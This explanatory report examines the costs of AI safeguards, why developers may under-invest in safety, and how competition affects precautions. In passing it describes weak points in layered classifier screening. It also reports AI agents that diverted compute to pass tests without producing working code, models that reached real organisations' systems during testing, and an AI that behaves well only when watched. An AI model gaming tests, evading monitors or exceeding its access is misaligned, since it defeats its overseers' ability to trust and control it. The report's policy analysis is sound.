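# AI safeguards and commercial incentives: why developers may under-invest, and how policymakers can weigh cost against protection

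## What does a safeguard cost, and who pays for it?

An AI safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system, before or after its release. A company applies some safeguards while developing a model, such as training it to decline dangerous requests or testing it for dangerous abilities before outsiders can use it. Others, such as monitoring and intervention, continue for as long as the model is in use. Monitoring means checking what a model and its users do, through automated screening, stored records or human review. Intervention means acting on what monitoring finds, by refusing a request, suspending an account, halting a run, withdrawing a model or telling the authorities. These safeguards take money, computing power, time and some of the users' privacy, while much of the protection goes to people who are not customers.

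The most capable general-purpose models come from a small group of frontier developers, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Many people use these models only through a downstream firm, a business that builds on a model supplied by another company, such as a bank with an automated help desk. Safeguards are now part of bringing a model to market. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

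### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a chemistry student asks a chatbot why a certain metal reacts violently with water. Alongside the model that writes the answer, the developer runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* compares it to an email spam filter. The paper describes a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, to separate worrying questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

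Developers screen the answer as well as the question. In Anthropic's early system one classifier scored the reply piece by piece as the model produced it, and the system cut the reply off once the score crossed a set limit. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compared the methods of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that all three had arrived at much the same shape: a cheap check on everything, and a stronger check on whatever the cheap one flags. (The two authors are developing a chip for this kind of screening, so they have a reason to dwell on its cost, but their account of current practice draws on the developers' own documents.)

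Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which the first check is a probe, a small program that adds very little computation because it reuses numbers the model already computes as it processes the text. If the probe flags the student's question, perhaps because it mentions an explosive reaction, a stronger classifier examines the question and answer together, since an answer can look harmless on its own. Here the stronger classifier clears the exchange, and the student gets an answer without noticing the extra check. Because a flag from the probe leads to another check rather than a refusal, the developer can set the probe to flag too much.

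Each saving has a drawback. If the cheap check misses a dangerous exchange, that exchange never reaches the stronger check. A developer can also spare the user a wait by checking the answer after sending it, but Manohararajah and Thangarasa point out that the user may have already read the text by the time the verdict arrives.

Some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on one request, hoping one gets through, or spread a break-in over many sessions and accounts. To find such patterns, a developer needs a stored record. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, even for business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees may open a conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential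 serious harm or the customer has asked in writing, and reviewers cannot alter the log of who opened it.

A person may also review a flagged exchange. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that automated systems can detect a signal without capturing the intent behind it, so OpenAI's trained reviewers read the exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, escalate it for closer review or decide that it warrants a ban. In a few grave cases, the company notifies the police.

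The mildest intervention, which a user might never notice, is to add instructions during a conversation that steer the reply away from, say, malware. Anthropic says in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that it can do this, and that it can also stop the reply altogether, warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI has a similar range of penalties and, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, lets users appeal and reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds.

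### Models the public has not met

Deployment means putting a model to use. In external deployment, the developer offers the model to customers or the public. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, often before its release, for programming and research that may include work on the next model. Staff may also give the model wider access to the company's systems than any customer would have.

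An unreleased model can still harm outsiders. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached the systems of real organisations during testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage those risks.

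Safeguards for internal use therefore look different. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates three settings. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. At public release, the company adds protection against misuse by large numbers of strangers. For internal traffic, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes escalating checks much like those for customers' requests, starting with probes and moving to a reviewing model, an investigating agent and finally human responders. Formal commitments have been slower to cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to covered models the company has deployed externally, but only "in some cases"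 to those it uses internally.

### Where the costs fall

Five costs recur, and the party that bears a cost first is often not the only one to bear it.

| Cost | Who bears it first | Who else may bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the checks | Developer | Downstream firms that add checks of their own; users, if prices rise |
| Wrongly blocked requests | User whose harmless task fails | Downstream firm whose product seems broken; the public, if the blocked work was useful research |
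| Delay to an answer or a release | User who waits | Developer and downstream firms, which earn later; the public, which gets the benefits later |
| Privacy | User whose words the company stores or reads | Downstream firms with duties of confidentiality; people whom users mention in conversation |
| Staff for review and appeals | Developer | Downstream firms that review their own alerts |

It can be hard to tell who finally pays for the computing a safeguard uses. In August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of its new safety monitoring directly to customers. eWeek expected the added computing to reduce profit margins instead. Both may be right for a while, but a company that absorbs a cost today can recover it through later prices or spend less on something else, and customers would have trouble telling which it had done.

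Downstream firms also pay for safeguards. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises businesses that build on Claude to run a moderation check on every prompt before it reaches the model and, for the fullest protection, to set up their own human review. Anthropic supplies some filters free of charge, but the downstream firm pays the reviewers' wages.

Checking a single answer may delay it by milliseconds, while a safeguard that is not ready can delay a whole model. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards were guiding the pace of its development.

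Anthropic's handling of stored records shows how a safeguard's costs can shift to customers. Many of its business customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty with the 30-day rule. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain documents, and they have to notify clients and amend contracts when a new outside party holds their data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes Anthropic's response, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the records for signs of serious misuse, but the alerts go to the customer and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storage and for moving data in and out. Help Net Security, in *Anthropic’s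 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, warned security teams that they would now have to staff the alert queue. The system reached public beta in November 2026, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. So customers regained some privacy in exchange for storage and staff costs. That is probably a good trade for a large bank, but a small firm with no security team is less able to take on the work.

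### Where the protection goes

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. A driver who pays for better brakes also protects pedestrians, who paid nothing towards them. AI safeguards similarly protect people who didn't pay for them, though some of the benefits return to those who did.

| Benefit | Who receives it | Did they buy the product? |
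|---|---|---|
| Fewer incidents, lawsuits and lost contracts | Developer | No, it sells the product |
| Early warning of stolen passwords or hijacked accounts | Downstream firms and their users | Yes |
| Help for a user in distress | The user; also family and friends | The user may have; the others often have not |
| Fewer scams, smear campaigns and faked intimate images | The people targeted | Often not |
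| Fewer cyberattacks | Owners and users of the systems under attack | Often not |
| Lower chance of a catastrophe, such as a biological attack | The public, in every country | Mostly not |

A safeguard can benefit people who aren't the developer's customers. In early 2026, OpenAI banned a network of accounts, run from Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency to take money from young men in Indonesia, as it reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The scammers were the ones using ChatGPT, and their targets didn't need an account to be cheated with its help or protected by the ban. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), the same round of bans covered accounts connected to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister and others whose holders posed as law firms and US officials.

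It is harder to say how much good these bans did. They show that people used the product for fraud and that the company acted, but not how many people avoided being defrauded or whether the swindlers moved to another company's model. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that, across the field, the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and faked intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain scarce. A developer can read its computing costs off an invoice, but it has no similar record of the fraud its safeguards prevented.

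### Two kinds of mistake

Monitoring can flag a harmless request or user as dangerous, which is a false positive, or let a dangerous one through, which is a false negative. The two mistakes tend to hurt different people. A false positive annoys a customer, who can complain or change supplier, while a false negative may injure someone who has no dealings with the company.

With a given classifier, a developer must trade missed dangerous requests against wrongly blocked harmless ones. The classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the score at which the system intervenes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of a million requests are dangerous. A lenient setting stops 80 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 harmless requests. A strict setting stops 95 but wrongly blocks 1%, or about 10,000. The strict setting therefore blocks about 600 more harmless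 requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. The ratio is this high because dangerous requests are rare, so even a small error rate on the harmless majority affects many people. Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on the harm the 15 additional answers could have done. Irritating 600 customers seems justified to prevent one answer containing plans for a biological weapon, but not to prevent one crude insult.

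A better classifier can reduce both mistakes together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26% in a much harder, expert-level one. A working chemist would have met far more false alarms than the student with the question about metal and water. Larger classifiers with the same resistance to attack generally raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that the smaller ones had lacked the ability to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

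A larger classifier needs more computing, however, so part of the choice between the two mistakes becomes a choice between making fewer mistakes and spending less money. Better engineering can ease that trade-off too. When Anthropic began to judge question and answer together, successful attacks in its human tests fell by more than half, but the computing cost rose by 50%. Putting the cheap probe in front then cut the total overhead to roughly 1%, and Anthropic reports that the finished system refused 87% fewer harmless requests than the original while holding up better against attack. Anthropic was measuring its own product, at particular settings and against the attacks its testers thought to try, but the results are still good evidence that the cost of a given level of protection can fall quickly. A rule that fixes today's method in law could therefore keep costs higher than necessary.

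Waiting for the price of safeguards to settle is also risky. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma" because acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A government has to decide how much protection to require of developers, and how much computing, delay, lost privacy and wrongful refusal to accept in return. It also has to decide who should pay, since the people a safeguard protects are often not the people who buy the product.

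## Why would a developer spend less on safety than the public would want?

A company that cares only about profit will spend on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar. The public would want it to keep spending as long as each extra dollar saves society as a whole more than a dollar. Whenever an accident costs the company less than it costs society, the company will spend less on safety than the public would want.

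### A worked example

Suppose a developer with no safeguards has a chance p of causing a serious accident in any year, and spending s dollars a year on safety cuts this chance to p·exp(−s/k). The constant k measures how expensive protection is, since each additional k dollars a year removes about 63% of the remaining chance. The developer's own loss from an accident, F, includes damages, repairs and lost customers. The loss to society as a whole, L, includes F.

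The developer's expected yearly cost is its spending plus its expected loss, or s + pF·exp(−s/k). Spending one more dollar reduces the expected loss by (pF/k)·exp(−s/k), and the total cost is lowest when that reduction equals one dollar. This happens when s = k·ln(pF/k), where ln is the natural logarithm. Replacing F with L gives the spending society would want, k·ln(pL/k).

Now take some invented numbers: p = 1%, k = $10 million, F = $10 billion and L = $100 billion.

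| | Developer's choice | Society's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on safety | $23 million | $46 million |
| Yearly chance of an accident | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected yearly harm to society | $100 million | $10 million |
| Spending plus expected harm | $123 million | $56 million |

The extra $23 million would prevent $90 million of expected harm a year. The developer would bear only $9 million of that harm itself, so it does not spend the extra money.

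These numbers are hypothetical, but some of the results hold for other values. As long as the developer spends anything, the shortfall is k·ln(L/F), whatever the original chance of an accident. The last dollar the developer spends prevents L/F dollars of harm to society, which is ten dollars here. If F is small enough, the developer spends nothing. With these values of p and k, that happens when F is $1 billion or less, even though society would still want the developer to spend $46 million.

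Cheap fixes often come first, so the example is optimistic in assuming that each $10 million removes the same fraction of the danger. Suppose the chance falls to p/(1 + s/k), so that the first halving costs $10 million, the second another $20 million and the third another $40 million. The developer now spends about $22 million, much as before, but society would want $90 million. Expected harm is about $316 million a year at the developer's choice and $100 million at society's. So when harm falls more slowly with spending, the gap between the two budgets can widen even if the developer's budget barely changes.

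Cheaper protection, by contrast, reduces expected harm. In the original example, if better engineering cut k from $10 million to $1 million, the developer would spend only $4.6 million, yet expected harm to society would fall from $100 million to $10 million. Correcting the developer's incentives while k stayed at $10 million would have achieved the same reduction. The sharp fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers therefore matters even if the company's own potential losses stay the same.

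### Why an accident costs the developer less than it costs society

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that market dynamics may lead companies to do less to reduce AI risks than would be best for society. It gives several reasons, each of which lowers F without lowering L.

Some of the harm falls on third parties, such as the targets of faked intimate images, who aren't customers and so can't respond by cancelling a subscription. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) includes such harm in a formal model of a firm deciding how widely to deploy AI that attackers might breach. A breach harms outsiders e times as much as it harms the firm, so the total harm is (1 + e) times the firm's own loss. (In the example above, e would be 9.) The modeled firm chooses how much AI to use, not how much to spend on safeguards, and it never deploys less than society would want and sometimes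 deploys more. An externality can therefore lead to too much deployment as well as too little protection.

The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged users, outsiders and nearly every sector vulnerable to harm from AI, but placed responsibility for preventing it chiefly on developers and the bodies that govern them. Air passengers and patients also depend on companies for their safety, but mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and low public tolerance for risk push aircraft makers and drug companies towards caution. The study describes comparable mechanisms for AI as at an early stage or absent. The survey recorded expert judgement about who should act and did not measure what developers spend.

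Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a million people $50 each, the total is $50 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $50. Companies also give less weight to harm that comes later. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a $10 billion loss due in ten years as a loss of about $3.9 billion today. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that uncertainty makes this worse, because the cost of a safeguard is immediate while its benefit is uncertain.

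Harm is also hard to trace to its source. A developer trains the model, another company builds the application, a third deploys it, and a user types the request. Outsiders seldom know fully how any of them managed the risk. If victims can trace only one accident in ten back to the developer, the developer can expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm, even if courts award full damages in every case they hear.

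A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, it loses only $10 billion, so the values of F and L in the example could arise even if courts worked perfectly. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Finally, safety can benefit paying customers without bringing in more money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from the standard economic result that companies would invest the right amount in a product's safety if markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm to expect from it. Buyers of AI are far from knowing this. As systems grow more complex, people outside the developer find it harder to judge how safe they are, and a buyer who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones has no reason to pay extra for care. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but that leaves them and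 the public exposed in the meantime, and it doesn't help if the failure is irreversible. Even a well-informed buyer may pay only the list price. A hospital that would pay triple for a more reliable model pays the same rate as a hobbyist, so the developer doesn't receive the extra money the hospital was willing to pay.

### How large is the gap in practice?

The theoretical case that developers under-invest in safety is much stronger than the empirical evidence. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic principles and evidence from other fields.

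Comparing budgets is of limited use in judging whether developers spend too little on safety. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an older post from the research organisation Apart, compares $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the larger figure must include a great deal of work on reliability, security, monitoring and oversight, and a reply on the authors' behalf conceded the point.

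Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or invented facts. The researchers argue that companies have a commercial reason to avoid these subjects, since the findings might slow sales or attract regulators.

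Commercial motives plausibly explain some of the missing research, but they can't be the whole explanation. Universities don't sell chatbots, and they managed only 6%. By the study's counts, the companies also gave a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, about 18% against 13%. And a company may do work that it never publishes, so papers are a poor guide to spending.

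### A supplier and its competing customers

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer deals directly with the public. When it sells to a downstream firm instead, any reward for safety must come through the price that firm pays. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this case.

Picture one supplier and several rival travel agencies that use its model for customer service. The supplier first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates its access fee with the supplier, decides how much safety training to add from its own data, and competes with the others for travellers. When a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation. The supplier loses nothing directly, and gains from safety only if it can charge more for a safer model. Accident costs fall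 with training data along a power curve, like the slower of the two curves in the worked example. (Gordon and Loeb used the same mathematical form in 2002 for security breaches.)

Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with the competition for travellers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can serve more people, including some who would otherwise have gone to a rival. Customers taken from rivals are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, so each agency trains its chatbot beyond the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. In Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), an agency's profit is about 2.3 times as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's profit is.

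Training above that level can still fall short of what the public would want, because industry profit leaves out the travellers. When Tsoy also counts what travellers gain from the services they buy, the agencies' own training exceeds the best level only under fairly intense competition, and never with just two agencies. This measure still omits the direct harm accidents do to travellers, which is covered separately in an appendix. More rivals don't always help, because each newcomer leaves the others with fewer sales and so less to gain from preventing accidents.

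The supplier can be the most efficient place to do the training, because its work improves every agency's chatbot at once. But it pays for the training before it negotiates fees, and the negotiation splits the benefit between the supplier and the agencies. If the supplier receives half of the value its training creates, it stops once another dollar of training would create less than two dollars of value. The agencies might all be better off paying for more, but each bargains alone, and the extra training would also help that agency's rivals.

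If the agencies also do some training themselves, they make up for whatever the supplier leaves undone, so the chatbots end up just as safe but at a higher total cost. If only the supplier does training, a shortfall leaves the chatbots less safe. The supplier invests more under a flat subscription than when it charges by the amount of text, because charging by use discourages use and leaves less profit to share.

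Tsoy then compares four kinds of government action.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Effect on profits | Risk or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the finished product | Rises if the standard exceeds what firms already do | Industry total can rise or fall; a strict standard lowers it | Firms may give up using AI |
| Audited minimum for the supplier's model | Never falls; rises once the minimum exceeds what firms would reach alone | A moderate minimum can raise the industry's total; a strict one lowers it | Supplier may leave the market |
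| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | Slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Rises if the right party receives them | Rise | Public money |

A government subsidy for safety training should go to whoever does the last of it. While the agencies still add their own training, paying the supplier to do more leads the agencies to do less, and the finished chatbots are no safer. The government would have to subsidise the agencies instead. Once the agencies have stopped adding training, the subsidy should go to the supplier.

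Shifting existing liability from the agencies to the supplier changes only the fees, because the supplier passes the cost on to the agencies. New liability makes accidents more expensive, but it also shrinks the business that would pay for preventing them.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in an earlier model that weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost curve and its lack of competition and bargaining. Policymakers should probably not rely heavily on either result, because the findings depend so much on the choice of cost curve. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and identical firms.

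The model's most important limit is that it leaves out catastrophes. It covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become rarer as training data accumulates. Its encouraging result about competition therefore applies where the firm that sells the product already bears much of the loss when something goes wrong.

### When the AI itself diverts resources

The travel agencies' chatbots make mistakes, but they don't pursue aims of their own. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers AI agents whose aims differ from their owners'. These agents carry out tasks with little supervision. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (which serves the world's central banks), asks whether market prices alone could keep them doing useful work.

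A coding agent might use some of its owner's computing capacity to pass performance tests without producing working software. In the model, the agent maximises the sum of the owner's expected profit and a score from this unauthorised task. The owner places no value on the score but cannot directly control how the agent uses the capacity. Each further unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score, so the agent stops diverting capacity when the next unit would reduce expected profit by more than it would raise the score.

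If agents throughout the economy divert more from useful work, firms have less useful AI for their engineers to work with. They then want fewer engineers, so wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI becomes more profitable. Diverting another unit therefore loses the owner more profit, which gives the agent a stronger reason not to do it. This restraint needs no monitoring, but it can work only on an agent whose objective gives some weight to its owner's profit.

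It weakens when diversion also endangers everyone. An agent's unauthorised actions may damage other firms' systems, or trouble at one firm may spread through software that many share. Pinter assumes that such a common loss destroys part of firms' income but does not affect the agent's score, because the agent keeps credit for tests it has already passed. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less valuable relative to the score, so agents divert more, which makes the loss more likely still. If the loss cut profit and score by the same proportion, this feedback would disappear, but the danger to firms would remain.

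The same economy can then settle at very different levels of diversion. With one set of illustrative numbers, in which a common loss destroys 99% of output, the model has three equilibria, with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The middle one is unstable. If agents expect little diversion, useful work is worthwhile and they divert little, while expecting heavy diversion also tends to bring it about.

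Private and social losses also differ when owners decide how much AI capacity to buy. Each owner accounts for its own exposure to a common loss but treats the probability of that loss as fixed, because one firm barely affects it, even though all the owners together affect it considerably. In Pinter's one-sector illustration, owners install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for society. With two sectors, however, more AI in device-making can make software relatively scarce and expensive, which draws software agents back to useful work. In that case, a charge on AI capacity in device-making lowers welfare.

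Owners can also buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that doesn't work. Without the common loss, they buy slightly too much. When every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, but no single owner takes these effects into account. With the common loss, owners may buy too much or too little. Moving some money from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare, at least for small changes, so the balance between the two budgets may be a better target for policy than the safety budget alone.

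Pinter had no data from real firms and instead asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. But two of the 36 scenarios implied yearly chances of about 68% and 83%. These guesses about hypothetical firms help show how the equations behave, but they are of very little use as a forecast.

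### When customers do pay for safety

However, safety also attracts customers. A bank will not build on a model that leaks its clients' files, and a developer known for unreliable products will lose contracts. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that releasing risky models could damage a developer's reputation and the trust placed in it, which may reward safety more in the long run than short-term pressures suggest.

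*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the reply as a general rule. AI companies fund safety until another dollar spent on it brings the same commercial benefit as another dollar spent on making their models more capable. This can be a stricter test than the one in the worked example. If a dollar spent on capability earns two dollars, perhaps because the company is racing its rivals, the company stops spending on safety once another dollar would save it less than two. The developer in the example would then spend $16 million on safety instead of $23 million.

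Incidents strengthen the commercial case for safety. The post argues that companies saw much better reasons to invest in safety and security after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company. In the example, an incident raises F because customers and legislators will be less forgiving next time. But each doubling of F adds only about $7 million to the developer's safety budget, and F would have to rise tenfold before the developer would choose to spend what society wants.

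The process has been compared to a thermostat. Warning signs make people worry, which leads to more safety work, which reduces the warning signs until people relax again. The adjustment can come late and in sudden jumps. More seriously, it responds to the problems people can see, which may be a poor measure of how safe the systems are.

Customer demand therefore gives developers a good reason to prevent harm that falls on the buyer, appears quickly and clearly comes from the product. Examples include invented citations in a legal brief and an office agent deleting a customer's files. Business customers notice such failures and can switch to another developer.

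The risk of losing customers gives a developer less reason to spend on safety when the product harms people by giving them what they want. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits against Character.ai, which makes chatbot companions, alleging that its bots were "addictive-by-design" and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. If the allegations are right, the addictive design that kept those customers coming back also made the product more dangerous.

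When customers themselves do the harm, demand can even push a developer toward weaker safeguards. A swindler would rather have fewer of them. Honest customers gain little when the developer stops a fraud against strangers, and some of their own requests are wrongly blocked. The victims' losses affect the developer only through the law, public anger or the scruples of the people who run the company.

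Market pressure is least likely to produce enough safety spending when the risk is a catastrophe. The developer could pay for only a fraction of the harm, and customers cannot learn from a first disaster in time to prevent it. Smaller incidents may give warning, which would push the developer to spend more. But an AI that behaved well only while people were watching would give few warnings, and the developer could cut its safety budget while the danger grew.

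## Does competition between developers weaken safety or strengthen it?

A developer with rivals has an extra reason to spend less on safety. Another month of testing costs money for wages and computing, and it may also let a competitor release first. Some people who run AI companies reply that rivalry can also improve safety, because staff and customers prefer a careful company and its competitors then have to match it.

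### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B are about to release similar models. The first to release will earn $8 billion and the second $2 billion. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first and so expects $5 billion. Either can hurry by skipping safety tests, but each hurried model has a 20% chance of causing an accident that costs both companies $10 billion in lost sales. Each hurried model therefore lowers both companies' expected profit by $2 billion. With these invented numbers, the expected profits in billions of dollars are:

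| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A hurries | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B is careful, A earns $6 billion by hurrying and $5 billion by being careful. If B hurries, A earns $1 billion by hurrying too and nothing by being careful. A therefore hurries whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each earns $1 billion, though each could have earned $5 billion if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to outsiders. That harm makes the result worse for society but does not change what either company does.

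A fairly small change would reverse the result. If a company expected hurrying to add more than $1 billion to what it would pay in damages or fines, being careful would be its best choice whatever its rival did. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while at OpenAI, think the legal and market pressures on drug companies work this way. Those companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety.

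The table is also based on the assumption that being first is an advantage. The three researchers acknowledge that it may not be, since a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research and from the market's response. A company that gains less by being first has less reason to skip tests.

### How the number of rivals and their knowledge change the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extended the argument to any number of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

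A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is ε·se/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more, and more precautions when μ is large, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions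 helps little. Once μ reaches en, they choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the greatest risks, since a strong team will probably win without them. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stop the second team from overtaking it. A leader far ahead can be completely safe, while a leader with a close rival cannot. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

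| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and the teams are always safest when none of them knows its own or any other team's capability. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found that they can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. The winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. In this case, with μ (the importance of skill) at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

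These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one finish line, no customers or courts, and no small accidents to learn from. Its result about knowledge concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, so it is a reason to be cautious about publishing how close competitors are to one another, but not a reason to keep safeguards secret. Real developers also release one AI model after another, and a company that expects to face the same rivals again has more reason to keep an agreement with them than it would in a single race.

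### When rivals can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five conditions that make it easier for companies to develop AI carefully, expecting that others will too. Companies can still compete on everything else. Four of the conditions correspond to A's four payoffs in the table above.

| Condition | What it means | A's payoff in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 5 |
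| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if its rival hurries | 0 |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by hurrying alone | 6 |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both hurry | 1 |

The remaining condition is trust. With the original payoffs, trust makes no difference, because A does better by hurrying even if it is certain that B will be careful. But suppose hurrying alone earned $4 billion instead of $6 billion. A would then do better to be careful if it thought B was at least slightly more likely than not to be careful too. If a careful company also earned half a billion dollars when its rival hurried, A would only need to think B's chance of being careful was a little over one in three. Measures that make hurrying less profitable therefore also reduce how much the companies have to trust each other.

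### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stricter safeguards. If a model reached a threshold before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to hold back the model's training or release, whatever other companies were doing.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

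Some promises to delay remain, but they now depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic cannot yet match them. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors in the July 2026 version.

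The new policy weakens Anthropic's promise to stop but commits the company to disclose more. It requires public goals for safety work and a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report for the company's most capable models.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and led the rewrite, defends it partly because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also denies that the present situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both were careful, so a deal they could trust would suit them both. If Karnofsky is right that some developers would rather race, a voluntary agreement would not hold them back, and only a government could.

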